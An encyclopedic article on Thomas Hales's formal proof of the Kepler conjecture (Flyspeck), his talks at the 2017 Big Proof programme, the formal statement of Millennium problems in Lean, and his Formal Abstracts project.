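# Thomas Hales and the 2017 Big Proof programme at the Isaac Newton Institute

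## The Kepler proof and the Big Proof programme

Big Proof was a six-week research programme on doing and checking mathematics by computer. The Isaac Newton Institute for Mathematical Sciences, a research centre in Cambridge, hosted it from 26 June to 4 August 2017. Thomas Hales of the University of Pittsburgh was one of the speakers. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson had proved the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no packing of equal spheres in space is denser than the familiar pyramid stacking. He then led a long effort to check a proof of it by computer. In Cambridge he argued for putting the statements of current mathematics into a computer's language first and leaving the proofs for later, an idea that became his Formal Abstracts project.

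### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof by fixed logical rules. People or machines write the definitions, statements and proofs in the program's language. A proof written this way is called a formal proof, and translating ordinary mathematics into the language is called formalization. Formalization is slow because mathematicians leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in.

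*A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) gives two inequalities, simple enough to check by hand, that no real number satisfies together: x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. To prove this in a proof assistant, a user types the statement and assumes, for contradiction, that some x satisfies both. The user then claims x² ≥ 4, citing a library theorem that if 0 ≤ a ≤ b, then a² ≤ b². The program substitutes 2 for a and x for b, checks that the theorem's conditions hold, and accepts the line. Adding x ≥ 2 to x² ≥ 4 gives x + x² ≥ 6, which together with the first inequality gives 6 ≤ 3. This is false, so the program records the original statement as a theorem. If the user had typed x ≥ 1 by mistake, the same steps would have given only x + x² ≥ 2, which doesn't contradict the first inequality. The proof would fail at that point, as it should, since x = 1 satisfies both inequalities.

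HOL Light, one of the two proof assistants that Hales's team used, has a core of a few hundred lines of code, with ten rules of inference and three axioms. The rest of the code helps the user find lemmas or do algebra, but it can produce a theorem only by calling the core, so a bug there can make a proof fail but cannot make a false statement pass. The core cannot check whether a statement means what the user intended. If the team had defined "packing" incorrectly, they would have had a valid proof of a different theorem. Hales and his colleagues therefore still want a human auditor to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

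### The conjecture and its referees

Johannes Kepler stated the conjecture in 1611, in a booklet on why snowflakes have six corners. The pyramid stacking fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 per cent. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew that no regular lattice of balls does better, so the difficult cases are irregular arrangements. Some of these pack neighbours around a single ball more tightly than the pyramid does, and a proof has to show that no arrangement can sustain this across the whole of space. László Fejes Tóth set out a strategy in 1953 and was the first to suggest using a computer.

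Hales and Ferguson announced their proof in August 1998. The proof first divides space into cells fitted to the packing being studied, which reduces a question about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its near neighbours. If the conjecture were false, there would be a cluster of neighbours whose pattern could be drawn as a graph (points joined by lines) that meets a long list of conditions. Hales calls such graphs "tame". A computer search lists every tame graph, and further calculations show that no real arrangement of balls can produce any of them.

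*Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that they worked for years until they "became exhausted and quit". According to *Machine-Assisted Proofs ICM 2018 Panel* (Davenport, Poonen and colleagues, 2018), the journal printed an abridged, "uncertified" version in 2005. The full proof appeared elsewhere in 2006, nearly eight years after submission.

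The referees found that every assertion they checked in detail was essentially correct, and they were strongly convinced of the approach. They could not check everything because there was too much of it, including a good deal of computer code. They were right about the theorem, but Hales and colleagues later found and repaired an error in the hardest estimate of the printed proof.

### Flyspeck

Hales announced the Flyspeck project in January 2003, at a mathematics meeting in Baltimore. The name expands the letters FPK, for "Formal Proof of Kepler". Hales admits that he began it out of frustration, as a way around the referees, though he also believed that formalization would become very important to mathematics. Groups in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh did most of the work. The project took about 20 work-years and produced about half a million lines of proof script.

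The team formalized a reworked version of the 1998 proof. When Hales tried to write out the original precisely, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal published a better way of dividing space into cells, which made the text much shorter but required longer computer calculations, and Hales rebuilt the argument around it. Hales and colleagues therefore do not claim that the original proof or its code was free of error. They corrected hundreds of small mistakes during the work.

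The formal statement avoids the notion of density altogether. Take balls of radius 1 and let V be the set of their centres, so that any two distinct points of V lie at least 2 apart. The theorem is that for every such V there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a spherical container of radius r holds at most

πr³/√18 + cr²

points of V. To recover the usual form, note that a ball has volume 4π/3 and the container 4πr³/3, so N balls fill a fraction N/r³ of it. Dividing the bound by r³ gives π/√18 + c/r, and the second term, which absorbs whatever happens at the container's wall, shrinks to nothing as r grows.

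Hales and colleagues split the proof into four parts:

| Part | Proof assistant | Size | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the proof | HOL Light | most of the proof script | about 5 hours |
| Linear programs | HOL Light | 43,078 programs | about 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light, in parallel sessions | nearly 1,000, cut into more than 23,000 pieces | about 5,000 processor-hours |
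| List of tame graphs | Isabelle | 18,762 graphs | a few hours |

The nonlinear inequalities took so long because HOL Light had to derive every arithmetic operation as a theorem. The method is interval arithmetic, which replaces a number that a computer cannot store exactly with a pair of bounds. For example, π can be replaced with [3.14, 3.15]. Suppose one wants to show that x − arctan x is positive for all x between 1 and 2. Putting the whole interval into the formula gives the bounds [−0.11, 1.22], which don't prove the claim because the lower bound is negative. Computing the value at the midpoint 1.5 and using the derivatives to limit how much the function can differ from it tightens the bounds to [0.108, 0.927], which proves the claim. If the bounds are still too loose, the program cuts the region into smaller boxes and repeats the calculation on each. The Flyspeck inequalities have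 up to six variables, so the number of boxes grows quickly.

The team eliminated the tame graphs one by one using linear programs, which are systems of inequalities without squares or products of variables. In the earlier pair of inequalities, for example, we can replace x² with a new variable y and ignore its connection to x, except that y ≥ 4. This leaves x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4. Rewriting the last two as −x ≤ −2 and −y ≤ −4 and adding all three gives 0 ≤ −3, a contradiction. In the real cases, the inequalities must be multiplied by weights before the variables cancel. Because weights are hard to find but easy to check, an outside program found them and HOL Light only did the sum, so nobody had to trust the outside program. For about half of the graphs, a single linear program was too crude, and the team had to split the problem into cases.

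In 2009 the team still planned to use three proof assistants. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) assigns the nonlinear inequalities to Coq and the linear programs to Isabelle. Alexey Solovyev later did both in HOL Light, and only the graph list, which Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow had formalized early on, stayed in Isabelle. The list suited Isabelle because the search runs through about two billion graphs, and Isabelle, unlike HOL Light, can turn a definition into an ordinary fast program, run it, and accept the result as a theorem.

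The theorem proved in HOL Light is therefore conditional. It states that the Kepler conjecture is true if the nonlinear inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. The inequalities were proved in other HOL Light sessions. For the completeness of the list, the team translated Isabelle's statement into HOL Light by hand and assumed it there. Hales calls this translation the weakest link of the project. The risk is limited because the statement concerns only finite objects, so the differences between the two logics do not affect its truth, and because both programs read the list of graphs from the same master file. An auditor would still have to check for mistakes in copying the definitions.

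The last big calculations ran in July and August 2014. The paper, which has 22 authors, appeared as a preprint in January 2015 and in the journal *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* in 2017. Davenport and colleagues point out that although Hales had started the project to get past the referees, it spent three years under review itself, and they add that "formal" does not mean "simple". But the new referees had a more manageable job, and one of them reran the entire verification.

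### Six weeks in Cambridge

The publication of the Kepler proof coincided with the Big Proof programme. David Abrahams, the director of the Isaac Newton Institute, wrote in the foreword to its *Annual Report 2016-17* that Hales announced the publication at the institute.

Flyspeck was also part of the reason for holding the programme. Lawrence Paulson, one of the organisers, recalls in *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* (2023) that the programme's web page singled out the formal proofs of the Kepler conjecture, the four colour theorem (four colours suffice for any flat map) and the odd order theorem, a result about finite groups with a long proof. He thought that mathematicians could no longer ignore formalization and that large problems remained. In *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle*, he acknowledges that some people doubted the famous examples had much to do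 with the mathematics of the day. Formalizing brand-new work would test whether those doubts were justified.

Natarajan Shankar of SRI International, a research institute in California, led the eight organisers. Georges Gonthier of the French institute INRIA had directed the formal proofs of the four colour and odd order theorems. Leonardo de Moura of Microsoft had started Lean, a young proof assistant that Hales would choose for Formal Abstracts. The other organisers were Jeremy Avigad (Carnegie Mellon), Ursula Martin (Oxford), J Strother Moore (Austin and Edinburgh), and Paulson and Andrew Pitts (both Cambridge).

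The Isaac Newton Institute counted 83 participants in the programme, who spent a total of 1,770 days there, or about three weeks each. The workshop on computer-aided mathematical proof, held from 10 to 14 July, had 111 participants. The speakers announced in *Call for participation* (Avigad 2017) included Hales, the historian Stephanie Dick and Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields Medallist who had turned to formal proof because he feared undetected mistakes in his own work. There are 70 recordings from the six weeks, ranging from beginners' tutorials on particular proof assistants to talks on machine learning and computer algebra.

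### The agenda

The Isaac Newton Institute's *Big proof* (2017) stated the programme's aim as bringing "proof technology into mainstream mathematical practice". The programme was to gather mathematicians who wanted to use such tools in their research, logicians working on the foundations of formalization, and computer scientists who built and applied the tools. A key expected output was "a concrete, long-term research agenda" for making computer reasoning a basic means of creating, storing and spreading mathematical knowledge.

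A panel on the last afternoon of the workshop, 14 July, was meant to contribute to that agenda. Shankar chaired it, and the billed panellists were Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, and Patrick Ion, a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* who had helped found a trust to digitise mathematical knowledge. The recording, *Panel on future directions for Big Proof* (Gowers, Shankar and Ion, 2017), lasts 52 minutes.

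Five days later the discussion moved to the Alan Turing Institute in London for a day with industry. The event page, the Isaac Newton Institute's *Big Proof* (2017), repeats the promise of a research agenda. It explains that academics needed systems that search and reason in ways more natural to a mathematician, while companies were running into the limits of automation and the slowness of existing methods. The timetable from the Newton Gateway to Mathematics, the Newton Institute's arm for outside contacts, lists Hales alongside speakers on chip design, finance and Facebook's software.

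In May 2019 the institute paid for a follow-up workshop in Edinburgh. Lewis, Buzzard and Corneli (2019) had shared the dates, 27 to 31 May, with Lean users in *Workshops* that January. OpenDreamKit, a European project for open mathematical software that sent two participants, lists five initiatives for the workshop to carry forward from 2017: foundations, social processes, interchange formats and repositories, automation, and applications. It gives only these headings, but the 2017 documents and the experience of Flyspeck make it fairly clear what they cover.

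"Pragmatic foundations" concerns choosing an underlying logic by how well it serves people who write real mathematics in it. HOL Light and Isabelle sort objects into simple types such as numbers and functions. Coq and Lean allow types that depend on values, so lists of length n have a separate type for each n. Many users of these systems think advanced mathematics requires such types. Paulson disagrees, objecting that two equal values need not give the same type, so a list of length m + n does not automatically count as a list of length n + m. Voevodsky was promoting another foundation, homotopy type theory.

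Social processes are the ways mathematicians divide up, explain and teach their work. Flyspeck had shown that a proof assistant changes how they divide it up. Once the team had fixed the definitions and the statements of the lemmas, it could accept a proof of any lemma from anyone, anywhere, because the program checked it. Education had been a separate item in the 2017 description, but the Edinburgh list put learning under social processes.

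Interchange formats would let one proof assistant use results proved in another, and repositories would keep those results where people can find them. The hand translation between Isabelle and HOL Light shows the need for both, as does Hales's account of contributors bringing in three subtly different libraries for something as elementary as lists.

Automation means having the program fill in routine steps, and "scalable" automation keeps working as the library of known theorems grows. Users of HOL Light must cite nearly every theorem by name, and Hales recorded about ten thousand of his own searches for the right one. How far automation could go was an open question even among the organisers. In *Proofs and Things*, his slides for the first day in Edinburgh, Shankar (2019) quoted both the engineer Vannevar Bush's hope that people would one day click off arguments on a machine like sales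 on a cash register and the logician Alan Robinson's view that we are "a very long way from knowing how informal proofs work".

Finally, applications are uses of the same tools outside pure mathematics. By 2017 engineers had applied proof assistants to processors, compilers, operating system kernels and air traffic control, where errors can have serious consequences.

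## What Hales said in July 2017

Hales gave three recorded talks during Big Proof. Judging by their titles, two dealt with Flyspeck and with large proofs in general. The earliest talk, "Big Conjectures", focused on statements rather than proofs. The website of Formal Abstracts, the project he started that year, refers readers to the recording of that talk.

### The three talks

Hales gave his talk "Big Conjectures" at ten o'clock on Monday 10 July, the first morning of the workshop on computer-aided mathematical proof. He told the story of the referees and explained why he had started Flyspeck. In the talk's abstract (Hales 2017), he asked whether the technology that had checked complicated proofs could also "help us to understand the statements of complicated conjectures".

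His first example was the Millennium problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Another was the geometric Langlands conjecture, which matches two very different kinds of data attached to a curve. He also named the Kelvin problem, the problem of dividing space into cells of equal volume with the least surface area between them. A formal statement of the Kelvin problem has to leave a gap for the answer, which is not yet known.

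On Wednesday 19 July Hales spoke at the industry day in London. The Newton Gateway to Mathematics timetable lists him last before lunch, straight after Tom Melham of Oxford, whose subject was checking industrial chip designs. The institute published a 33-minute recording of Hales's talk, *New Challenges with Large Proofs* (2017), without an abstract. Judging by the title, he discussed the challenges that large proofs pose after Flyspeck.

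A week later, on the afternoon of 26 July, he gave an hour-long seminar in Cambridge during the fifth week of the programme. Hales's *An overview of the Flyspeck project* (2017) has no abstract either, but its title makes the subject fairly clear.

### The list from Obergurgl

Hales had been thinking about statements for some months. In March 2017 he gave a talk in Obergurgl, a village in the Austrian Alps. It was probably at AITP 2017, a conference on artificial intelligence and theorem proving, since he appears among the confirmed speakers in a call for papers on the Logic List, a mailing list for logicians. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, came across the slides three years later and quoted the last one in a discussion among Lean users (Buzzard 2020, *Hales 2017 Obergurgl*).

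That slide is about formalizing statements in automorphic representation theory, the area of number theory in which Hales wrote his doctorate. He warned that it would take "a great deal of work just to state the theorems" and listed what a proof assistant would need first. The list includes schemes, motives and stacks from algebraic geometry, class field theory, infinite-dimensional representations, Shimura varieties and four kinds of cohomology. It ends with perfectoid spaces and an ellipsis.

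Buzzard supposed that Hales had written this partly in jest, but by 2020 Buzzard thought the list was feasible in the long term. He, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot had defined perfectoid spaces in Lean in 2019, and Commelin joked that they were working through the list from right to left.

On an earlier slide, if Buzzard understood it correctly, Hales also asked whether categories of sheaves in HOL Light would have "enough injectives", a technical condition behind the usual definition of sheaf cohomology. If they did not, the logic that had sufficed for his proof of the Kepler conjecture might not support some of the definitions on the list.

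### Statements before proofs

Buzzard gave the fullest written account of Hales's argument in *The rise of formalism in mathematics*, his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2022. According to Buzzard, Hales had concluded that it had become feasible to build a system that understood the statements of all the theorems in the serious pure mathematics journals. Statements are easier than proofs, and they are a necessary first step because a computer can hardly help to answer a question it cannot understand.

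Buzzard wrote this summary on a single slide five years after the event, having since taken up the cause himself. It also shifts the emphasis a little. In his abstract, Hales asked whether formalization could help people understand a conjecture, while in Buzzard's version the computer has to understand it. The two aims are related, but a statement could serve one without the other.

Flyspeck supports the claim that statements are easier to formalise than proofs. Stating the Kepler conjecture requires only points, distances and a bound on a count, but the proof took half a million lines. Most current mathematics is harder to state, as the Obergurgl list shows. Buzzard followed his summary with a slide headed "Harder than it looks". He argued that a proof assistant must contain the mathematics of a whole undergraduate degree before anyone can state the research of 2022 in it. In 2017 no system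 had definitions of smooth manifolds, vector bundles, class groups and the basic cohomology theories. He blamed mathematicians, himself included, for having taken so little interest.

Still, this work is easier to share than the work of writing proofs. Once someone has defined a smooth manifold properly, every later statement about manifolds can use the definition, whereas much of a long proof serves only one theorem. Checking is the more serious difficulty. A proof assistant does not catch a faulty statement, so a statement may be harder to trust than a proof, even though it may be much quicker to write.

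The claim that statements must come first is true of any single theorem. Lean makes it easy to work in this order, because a user can type "sorry" in place of a missing proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library that contains open problems stated in Lean, with "sorry" where an AI system is meant to supply the proof. The library links to long proofs instead of including them, and it has a label for problems like Kelvin's that ask for a number, a function or a set.

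A statement can be useful before anyone proves it. For example, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on AI and mathematics, explains that once the Riemann hypothesis is stated in Lean, one can assume it and rigorously formalize any result that depends on it.

In mathematics as a whole, it is harder to put all the statements before the proofs. Some definitions make sense only after somebody has proved a theorem. Proving simple facts about a new definition is also one of the best ways to check that it is right, so a project that never proved anything would soon have trouble getting its statements right.

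The last step, from representing a question to answering it, is now the most dated. It was reasonable in 2017, because a proof assistant could work on a problem only through a formal statement, but language models can now read the problem in ordinary prose. In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), up to 10,000 AI agents worked for about 88 hours, and verification in Lean took another 17. The formal statement seems to have mattered more for checking the answer than for finding it. A weaker version of Hales's point still holds: a proof assistant cannot certify an answer to a question that nobody has stated in its language.

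### A short statement: the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It was open in 2017. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved it in Lean in November 2026, as MathWorld records. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* quotes the definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. It applies to every complex number s and consists of three conditions and a conclusion:

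| Part | In Lean | In words |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | `riemannZeta s = 0` | s is a zero of ζ |
| Second condition | `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | s is not one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on |
| Third condition | `s ≠ 1` | s is not 1 |
| Conclusion | `s.re = 1 / 2` | the real part of s is ½ |

Arrows meaning "implies" join the four parts, so the conclusion has to hold whenever all three conditions do.

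The second condition removes the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians have long understood. The natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so −2(n + 1) begins at −2. The third condition, s ≠ 1, excludes the point where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there, but the condition means a reader need not know what it is.

Most of the work lies behind the word "riemannZeta". The familiar formula is

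ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

but this sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, and ζ has no zeros there. For other values mathematicians use analytic continuation, which extends the function in the only way that keeps it differentiable. Suppose Mathlib had used the sum alone. By convention, Lean gives an infinite sum that does not converge the value 0. Then s = ¼ would count as a zero. It isn't 1 or a negative even number, and its real part isn't ½, so anybody could have "disproved" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines.

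*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added the proper function to Mathlib, along with the formal statement and a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. The extended Riemann hypothesis covers similar functions called Dedekind zeta functions. Google DeepMind omits it because Mathlib defines these functions only by their sums, so a naive statement would be provably false.

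There was a cheaper way to state the original hypothesis. DIMACS's *Introduction to Formalization*, from a 2020 project at a research centre at Rutgers University, goes through the Dirichlet eta function,

η(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …

The alternating signs make this sum converge whenever the real part of s is positive. The sum equals (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ)ζ(s), and the first factor is never zero when the real part of s lies strictly between 0 and 1. All the nontrivial zeros of ζ lie in that strip, so one can look for zeros of η there instead and avoid analytic continuation. According to Buzzard, Manuel Eberl had a statement in Isabelle by 2019, as part of formalizing most of a textbook on analytic number theory.

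### A missing definition: Yang–Mills

On 13 June 2017, four weeks before "Big Conjectures", a user called "Thales" asked on a physics forum, *What is a precise mathematical statement of the Yang-Mills and mass gap*. The user was a mathematician who was writing each of the Millennium problems in a proof assistant. The others seemed "quite routine", but Yang–Mills seemed to be "an under-specified request to develop a theory" rather than a conjecture. The username suggests T. Hales, and Buzzard, who looked for such a question in 2020, attributes it to him.

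Yang–Mills theory generalizes the equations of electromagnetism, and physicists use its quantum version to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together. The Clay problem asks for a proof that the quantum theory exists in four dimensions and has a "mass gap", meaning that every state other than the vacuum has at least some fixed positive energy. A formal statement would go roughly like this:

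1. For every symmetry group G of a certain kind, there is a quantum field theory.
2. This theory is the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory with group G.
3. It has a mass gap.

The first line is manageable because the Wightman axioms set out what a quantum field theory has to satisfy, and the third is manageable too. Hales could not write the second. He understood the classical Yang–Mills equation and the axioms, but not what was supposed to connect them. The official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, requires the theory to agree at short distances with the predictions of standard approximation methods, "as described in textbooks". Without a condition like this, the problem is far too easy, because the theory of a single free particle with positive mass satisfies the axioms and has a mass gap.

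A physicist had told Thales that a precise conjecture should be possible. One commenter thought the text by Jaffe and Witten was probably as precise as current knowledge allowed. Similarly, according to nLab, a wiki on mathematics and physics, the usual approximation methods fail for this theory when the force is strong, so someone has to build a framework before anyone can state the problem precisely.

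In a 2025 discussion, Buzzard recalled learning from "a talk of Hales" that the Yang–Mills problem is not well defined, and that mathematicians would know a solution when they saw one. He did not name the talk, but "Big Conjectures" is by far the most likely candidate. Its abstract mentions the Millennium problems, Hales had been struggling with Yang–Mills only weeks before, and Buzzard links to the recording in his 2022 lecture. The titles of the other two July talks suggest different subjects. Hales could, however, have repeated the remark later.

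Alex Meiburg was less pessimistic in the same discussion. He wrote that there are several reasonable sets of axioms for quantum field theory and that people generally expect them to be mostly equivalent. He would be satisfied with a formal version of any of them, though he thought producing one would be enough work for a doctorate in physics. This doesn't really contradict Hales. A doctoral student could choose a set of axioms and write down a precise conjecture, but the choice would settle questions that the Clay text leaves open, so the work would be as much physics and mathematics as translation.

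### The Millennium statements in 2026

The discussion had begun when Joseph (2025), in *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, announced an attempt to state all seven problems in Lean and invited corrections. He explained that he was not a mathematician. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* gives the state of the collection after an independent review in September 2026:

| Problem | Usable statement? | Form of the statement, or what is missing |
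|---|---|---|
| P versus NP | yes | two separate statements, P = NP and P ≠ NP |
| Riemann hypothesis | yes | equivalent to Mathlib's definition |
| Navier–Stokes | yes | four separate statements, as in the Clay text |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer | yes | a proof must also supply the analytic continuation of a function |
| Poincaré conjecture | yes | same form as the statement in Mathlib |
| Hodge conjecture | no | Mathlib lacks several of the definitions |
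| Yang–Mills | no | nothing ties the quantum theory to Yang–Mills |

Getting this far took many corrections, and Lean had accepted the faulty versions. For a time the definition of NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, included every problem. An early version of Navier–Stokes let the user choose the region of space and time, and Tomas Skrivan pointed out that the statement could be proved by choosing the empty set. Joseph had also added what he described as a stronger form of the Riemann hypothesis, that every zero is simple. David Loeffler noticed that the formula meant only that the zeros are isolated, which is an easy theorem.

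Another mistake was harder to remove. The Navier–Stokes prize is for proving either that smooth flows always exist or that some flow breaks down. It is natural to combine these into a single either-or statement, but logic alone proves that one of the two must hold. The maintainers removed a combined statement of this kind in June 2026, and removed it again in September after it came back in July.

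Writing the alternatives separately also makes the problem easier to understand, which Hales had asked about in his abstract. In the Clay text, the versions that claim smooth flows always exist assume that no outside force acts on the fluid. The versions that claim a breakdown allow a force, so the two kinds are not exact opposites and could both be true. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a breakdown in finite time, with a proof in Lean. According to The Pioneer, the fluid in that proof starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force. This settles the two breakdown versions, but does not by itself show that a breakdown can happen without a force.

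The Hodge conjecture is about which topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind. Joseph's collection had a statement of it that was true only because there was nothing to check. The definition of the shapes contained two conditions on their points, and one gave every nonempty shape more points than the other allowed, so only empty shapes satisfied both. Buzzard contributed a proof of this. Repairing the definition would have made the statement false, because a user could set the map from smaller shapes to topological features to zero. A correct version needs several constructions that nobody has yet added to Mathlib, and the maintainers call this a substantial project. Hales's "quite routine" was too optimistic here, although mathematicians agree on what the conjecture means.

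The Lean attempt at Yang–Mills ran into the gap that Hales had described in 2017. The quantum theory in the statement had no real connection to the Yang–Mills equation, and the reviewers found that a two-dimensional toy model satisfied the existence part.

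## Formal Abstracts, from proposal to standstill

Hales wanted to treat ordinary research papers as he had tried to treat the Millennium problems. A formal abstract, or "fabstract", contains formal statements of a paper's main results and the definitions they need, but not the proofs. The main results can be theorems, constructions, definitions or conjectures. According to the Formal Abstracts website, a fabstract is not a translation of the paper's ordinary abstract.

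### The proposal

In July 2018 Hales gave a talk called Formal Abstracts at a congress on mathematical software. He proposed a service that would meet three requirements:

1. It states the main theorems of every published mathematical paper in a language that both people and machines can read.
2. It links each term in those statements to a precise definition, in the same kind of language.
3. It grounds every statement and definition in some foundational system, such as set theory or type theory.

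One of his examples shows how much the second requirement involves. Fernando Codá Marques is known for a theorem that the Willmore energy of a torus in ordinary space is at least 2π². The Willmore energy is the integral of H² over the surface, where H is the average of the two principal curvatures at each point. A formal abstract must therefore define a torus, principal curvature and integration over a curved surface. Each of these definitions depends on others, down to the axioms.

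The slide with the three requirements is dated 6 January 2016, although the website says that Hales started the project in 2017. Both dates are probably right. The programme of the Joint Mathematics Meetings' *AMS Special Session on Mathematical Information in the Digital Age of Science* (2016) lists a talk by Hales in Seattle on 7 January, so he most likely made the slide for that talk. Patrick Ion, later a panellist at Big Proof, co-organised the session. In October 2017 Hales still called Formal Abstracts "my recently started project" in a University of Pittsburgh talk announcement (2017). He made the proposal about a year and a half before Big Proof, but the work seems to have begun around the time of the programme.

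### What the service was for

Hales argued that a computer can represent mathematics exactly but the external world only approximately, so a database of theorems could capture its subject in a way that a database of chemical compounds never will. He hoped that the service would bring the benefits of proof assistants to mathematicians in general and prepare the ground for machine learning in proofs. He also wanted it to set a standard for other sciences. He argued that many software bugs are logical errors and that everyone would be worse off if mathematicians promoted sloppy platforms.

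In August 2018, Floris van Doorn, who was about to join the project, described more everyday uses in a talk also called Formal Abstracts. Mathematicians could search for theorems by their content, or translate them from one human language into another. The project would collect matching formal and informal statements as training data for machine learning. A "Google Earth for mathematics" would let people explore the subject on a map. Authors could mark a term such as "Banach manifold" in the source file of a paper and link it to its formal definition.

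Contributors would submit their abstracts on a web page, without having to learn a proof assistant. A technical team in Hanoi, where part of the Flyspeck work had taken place, would turn the abstracts into polished formal scripts, and editors and referees would oversee the results. But van Doorn also told his audience that Formal Abstracts was "as of now vaporware" and that he had not yet worked on it himself.

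### Why Lean

The plan was to devise a language that several proof assistants could read, starting with Lean. In *Mathematical Definitions, Formally Speaking*, a talk at the Edinburgh workshop, Hales (2019) gave his reasons for choosing Lean. Its core was small enough for others to reimplement, in one case in about 2,000 lines, so a bug in the original was less of a worry. Mario Carneiro had built a model of Lean's logic within set theory. The notation was also clean, because a user could write x + y and Lean would infer which group the addition belonged to. Hales also lived in Pittsburgh, where the group at Carnegie Mellon was leading the development of Lean's library, and he regularly went to the group's meetings.

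He also had eleven complaints about Lean, first published on his blog in September 2018. Lean was slow and hard to learn. Its library had separate theorems for groups written with + and with ×, which he expected mathematicians to find absurd. The most worrying complaint for a permanent collection of definitions was that Lean kept changing. Lean 3 had broken the libraries written for Lean 2, and Lean 4 was certain to break those written for Lean 3.

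Buzzard (2018), in *Hales' review of Lean*, asked other Lean users what they thought of the list. Carneiro replied that the old libraries had "morally" made it into Lean 3, since their replacements covered the same material. Patrick Massot accepted several of the complaints about algebraic structures but did not know how to fix the problems. Reid Barton wondered how many of the faults were specific to Lean and how many were due only to the difficulty of formal methods. Faults due to that general difficulty were no reason for Hales to choose a different program.

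### Trouble with definitions

Mathematics has an enormous vocabulary. Hales compared it with the vocabulary of medicine, which has about 250,000 specialized terms, and noted that the standard classification of mathematics has over 6,000 subfields. His own proof of the Kepler conjecture introduced the terms "quoin", "crowded diagonal" and "penalty-free score". The conjecture can be stated without them, but a service for every published paper would also have to cover the papers that lead up to a famous theorem, and stating their main results often requires such terms.

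In 2018 Hales showed a poster by Kenny Lau, a student at Imperial College London, who had stated one case of the local Langlands correspondence in Lean. The final statement takes a few lines, but Lau's files came to 3,102.

The Fields Medals were a week away, so Hales took seven favourites from an online poll and asked how hard it would be to write formal abstracts of their main theorems. Maryna Viazovska's theorem, that no packing of equal balls in eight dimensions is denser than the E₈ packing, is fairly easy to state. Peter Scholze's work depends on perfectoid spaces, a notoriously difficult notion. Some good mathematics has no single main theorem to put into an abstract. For Alessio Figalli, Hales wrote two question marks and "Improved versions of this and that in optimal transport".

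Whoever writes a formal abstract has to work out which definitions a paper uses, because many words have several meanings. In the ordinary sense, a group is a set with a way of combining two elements, an element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element, such as the integers under addition. The more general notion of a "group object" applies the same pattern to other kinds of things. A group object among smooth manifolds is a Lie group, and one among topological spaces is a topological group. A Poisson–Lie group does not quite fit this pattern, because taking inverses generally reverses part of its structure instead of preserving it. A quantum group is not a group in the ordinary sense.

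Even the natural numbers cause difficulties. Mathematicians say that the natural numbers are a subset of the integers, but in the usual construction an integer is a collection of pairs of natural numbers with the same difference. The integer 3 is the collection of (3, 0), (4, 1), (5, 2) and so on, which is a different object from the natural number 3. Mizar, an older proof assistant based on set theory, cuts the copies of the natural numbers out of the integers and puts the originals in their place, which Hales calls "an act of butchery". HOL Light keeps the two number systems separate and uses an explicit function to convert the 3 in one to the 3 in the other. Both methods work, but a theorem written for one may need adjusting before it can be used with the other.

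Mathematicians also treat different objects as the same without saying so. In a proof assistant, (a, (b, c)) and ((a, b), c) are different objects because the pairs are nested differently. On paper, mathematicians treat them as the same, "except when we don't", as Hales put it. Similarly, one can construct the p-adic numbers, a number system used in number theory, either by filling gaps in the rational numbers or by taking fractions of p-adic integers. In a proof assistant, a theorem about one version does not automatically apply to the other.

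Voevodsky's univalence axiom offers a general solution by letting equivalent structures count as equal. Hales referred his audience to Krzysztof Kapulkin's talk in the ICMS programme on whether univalence was inevitable. A month later, van Doorn said that Formal Abstracts would not use homotopy type theory, the foundation built around the axiom.

The third requirement, a common foundation, guards against definitions that sound sensible but contradict themselves. Hales's example was the hypergame, a puzzle Zwicker published in 1987. The first player picks any game that must end after finitely many moves, and the players then play it. The hypergame lasts one move longer than the chosen game, so it must also end. But a player can pick the hypergame itself, the next player can do the same, and so on forever. Lean avoids this by sorting types into levels called universes. A hypergame belongs one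 level above the games it offers, so the level drops by one each time a player picks a hypergame, until only ordinary games are left and play has to end.

### The grant and the finite simple groups

In 2018 the Sloan Foundation, an American research charity, gave Hales $582,852. The foundation's *University of Pittsburgh* (2018) describes "an international army of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers" who would translate results from the abstracts of thousands of papers. It gives the purpose as software and services to turn these results into data that machines could search, check, compute with and learn from.

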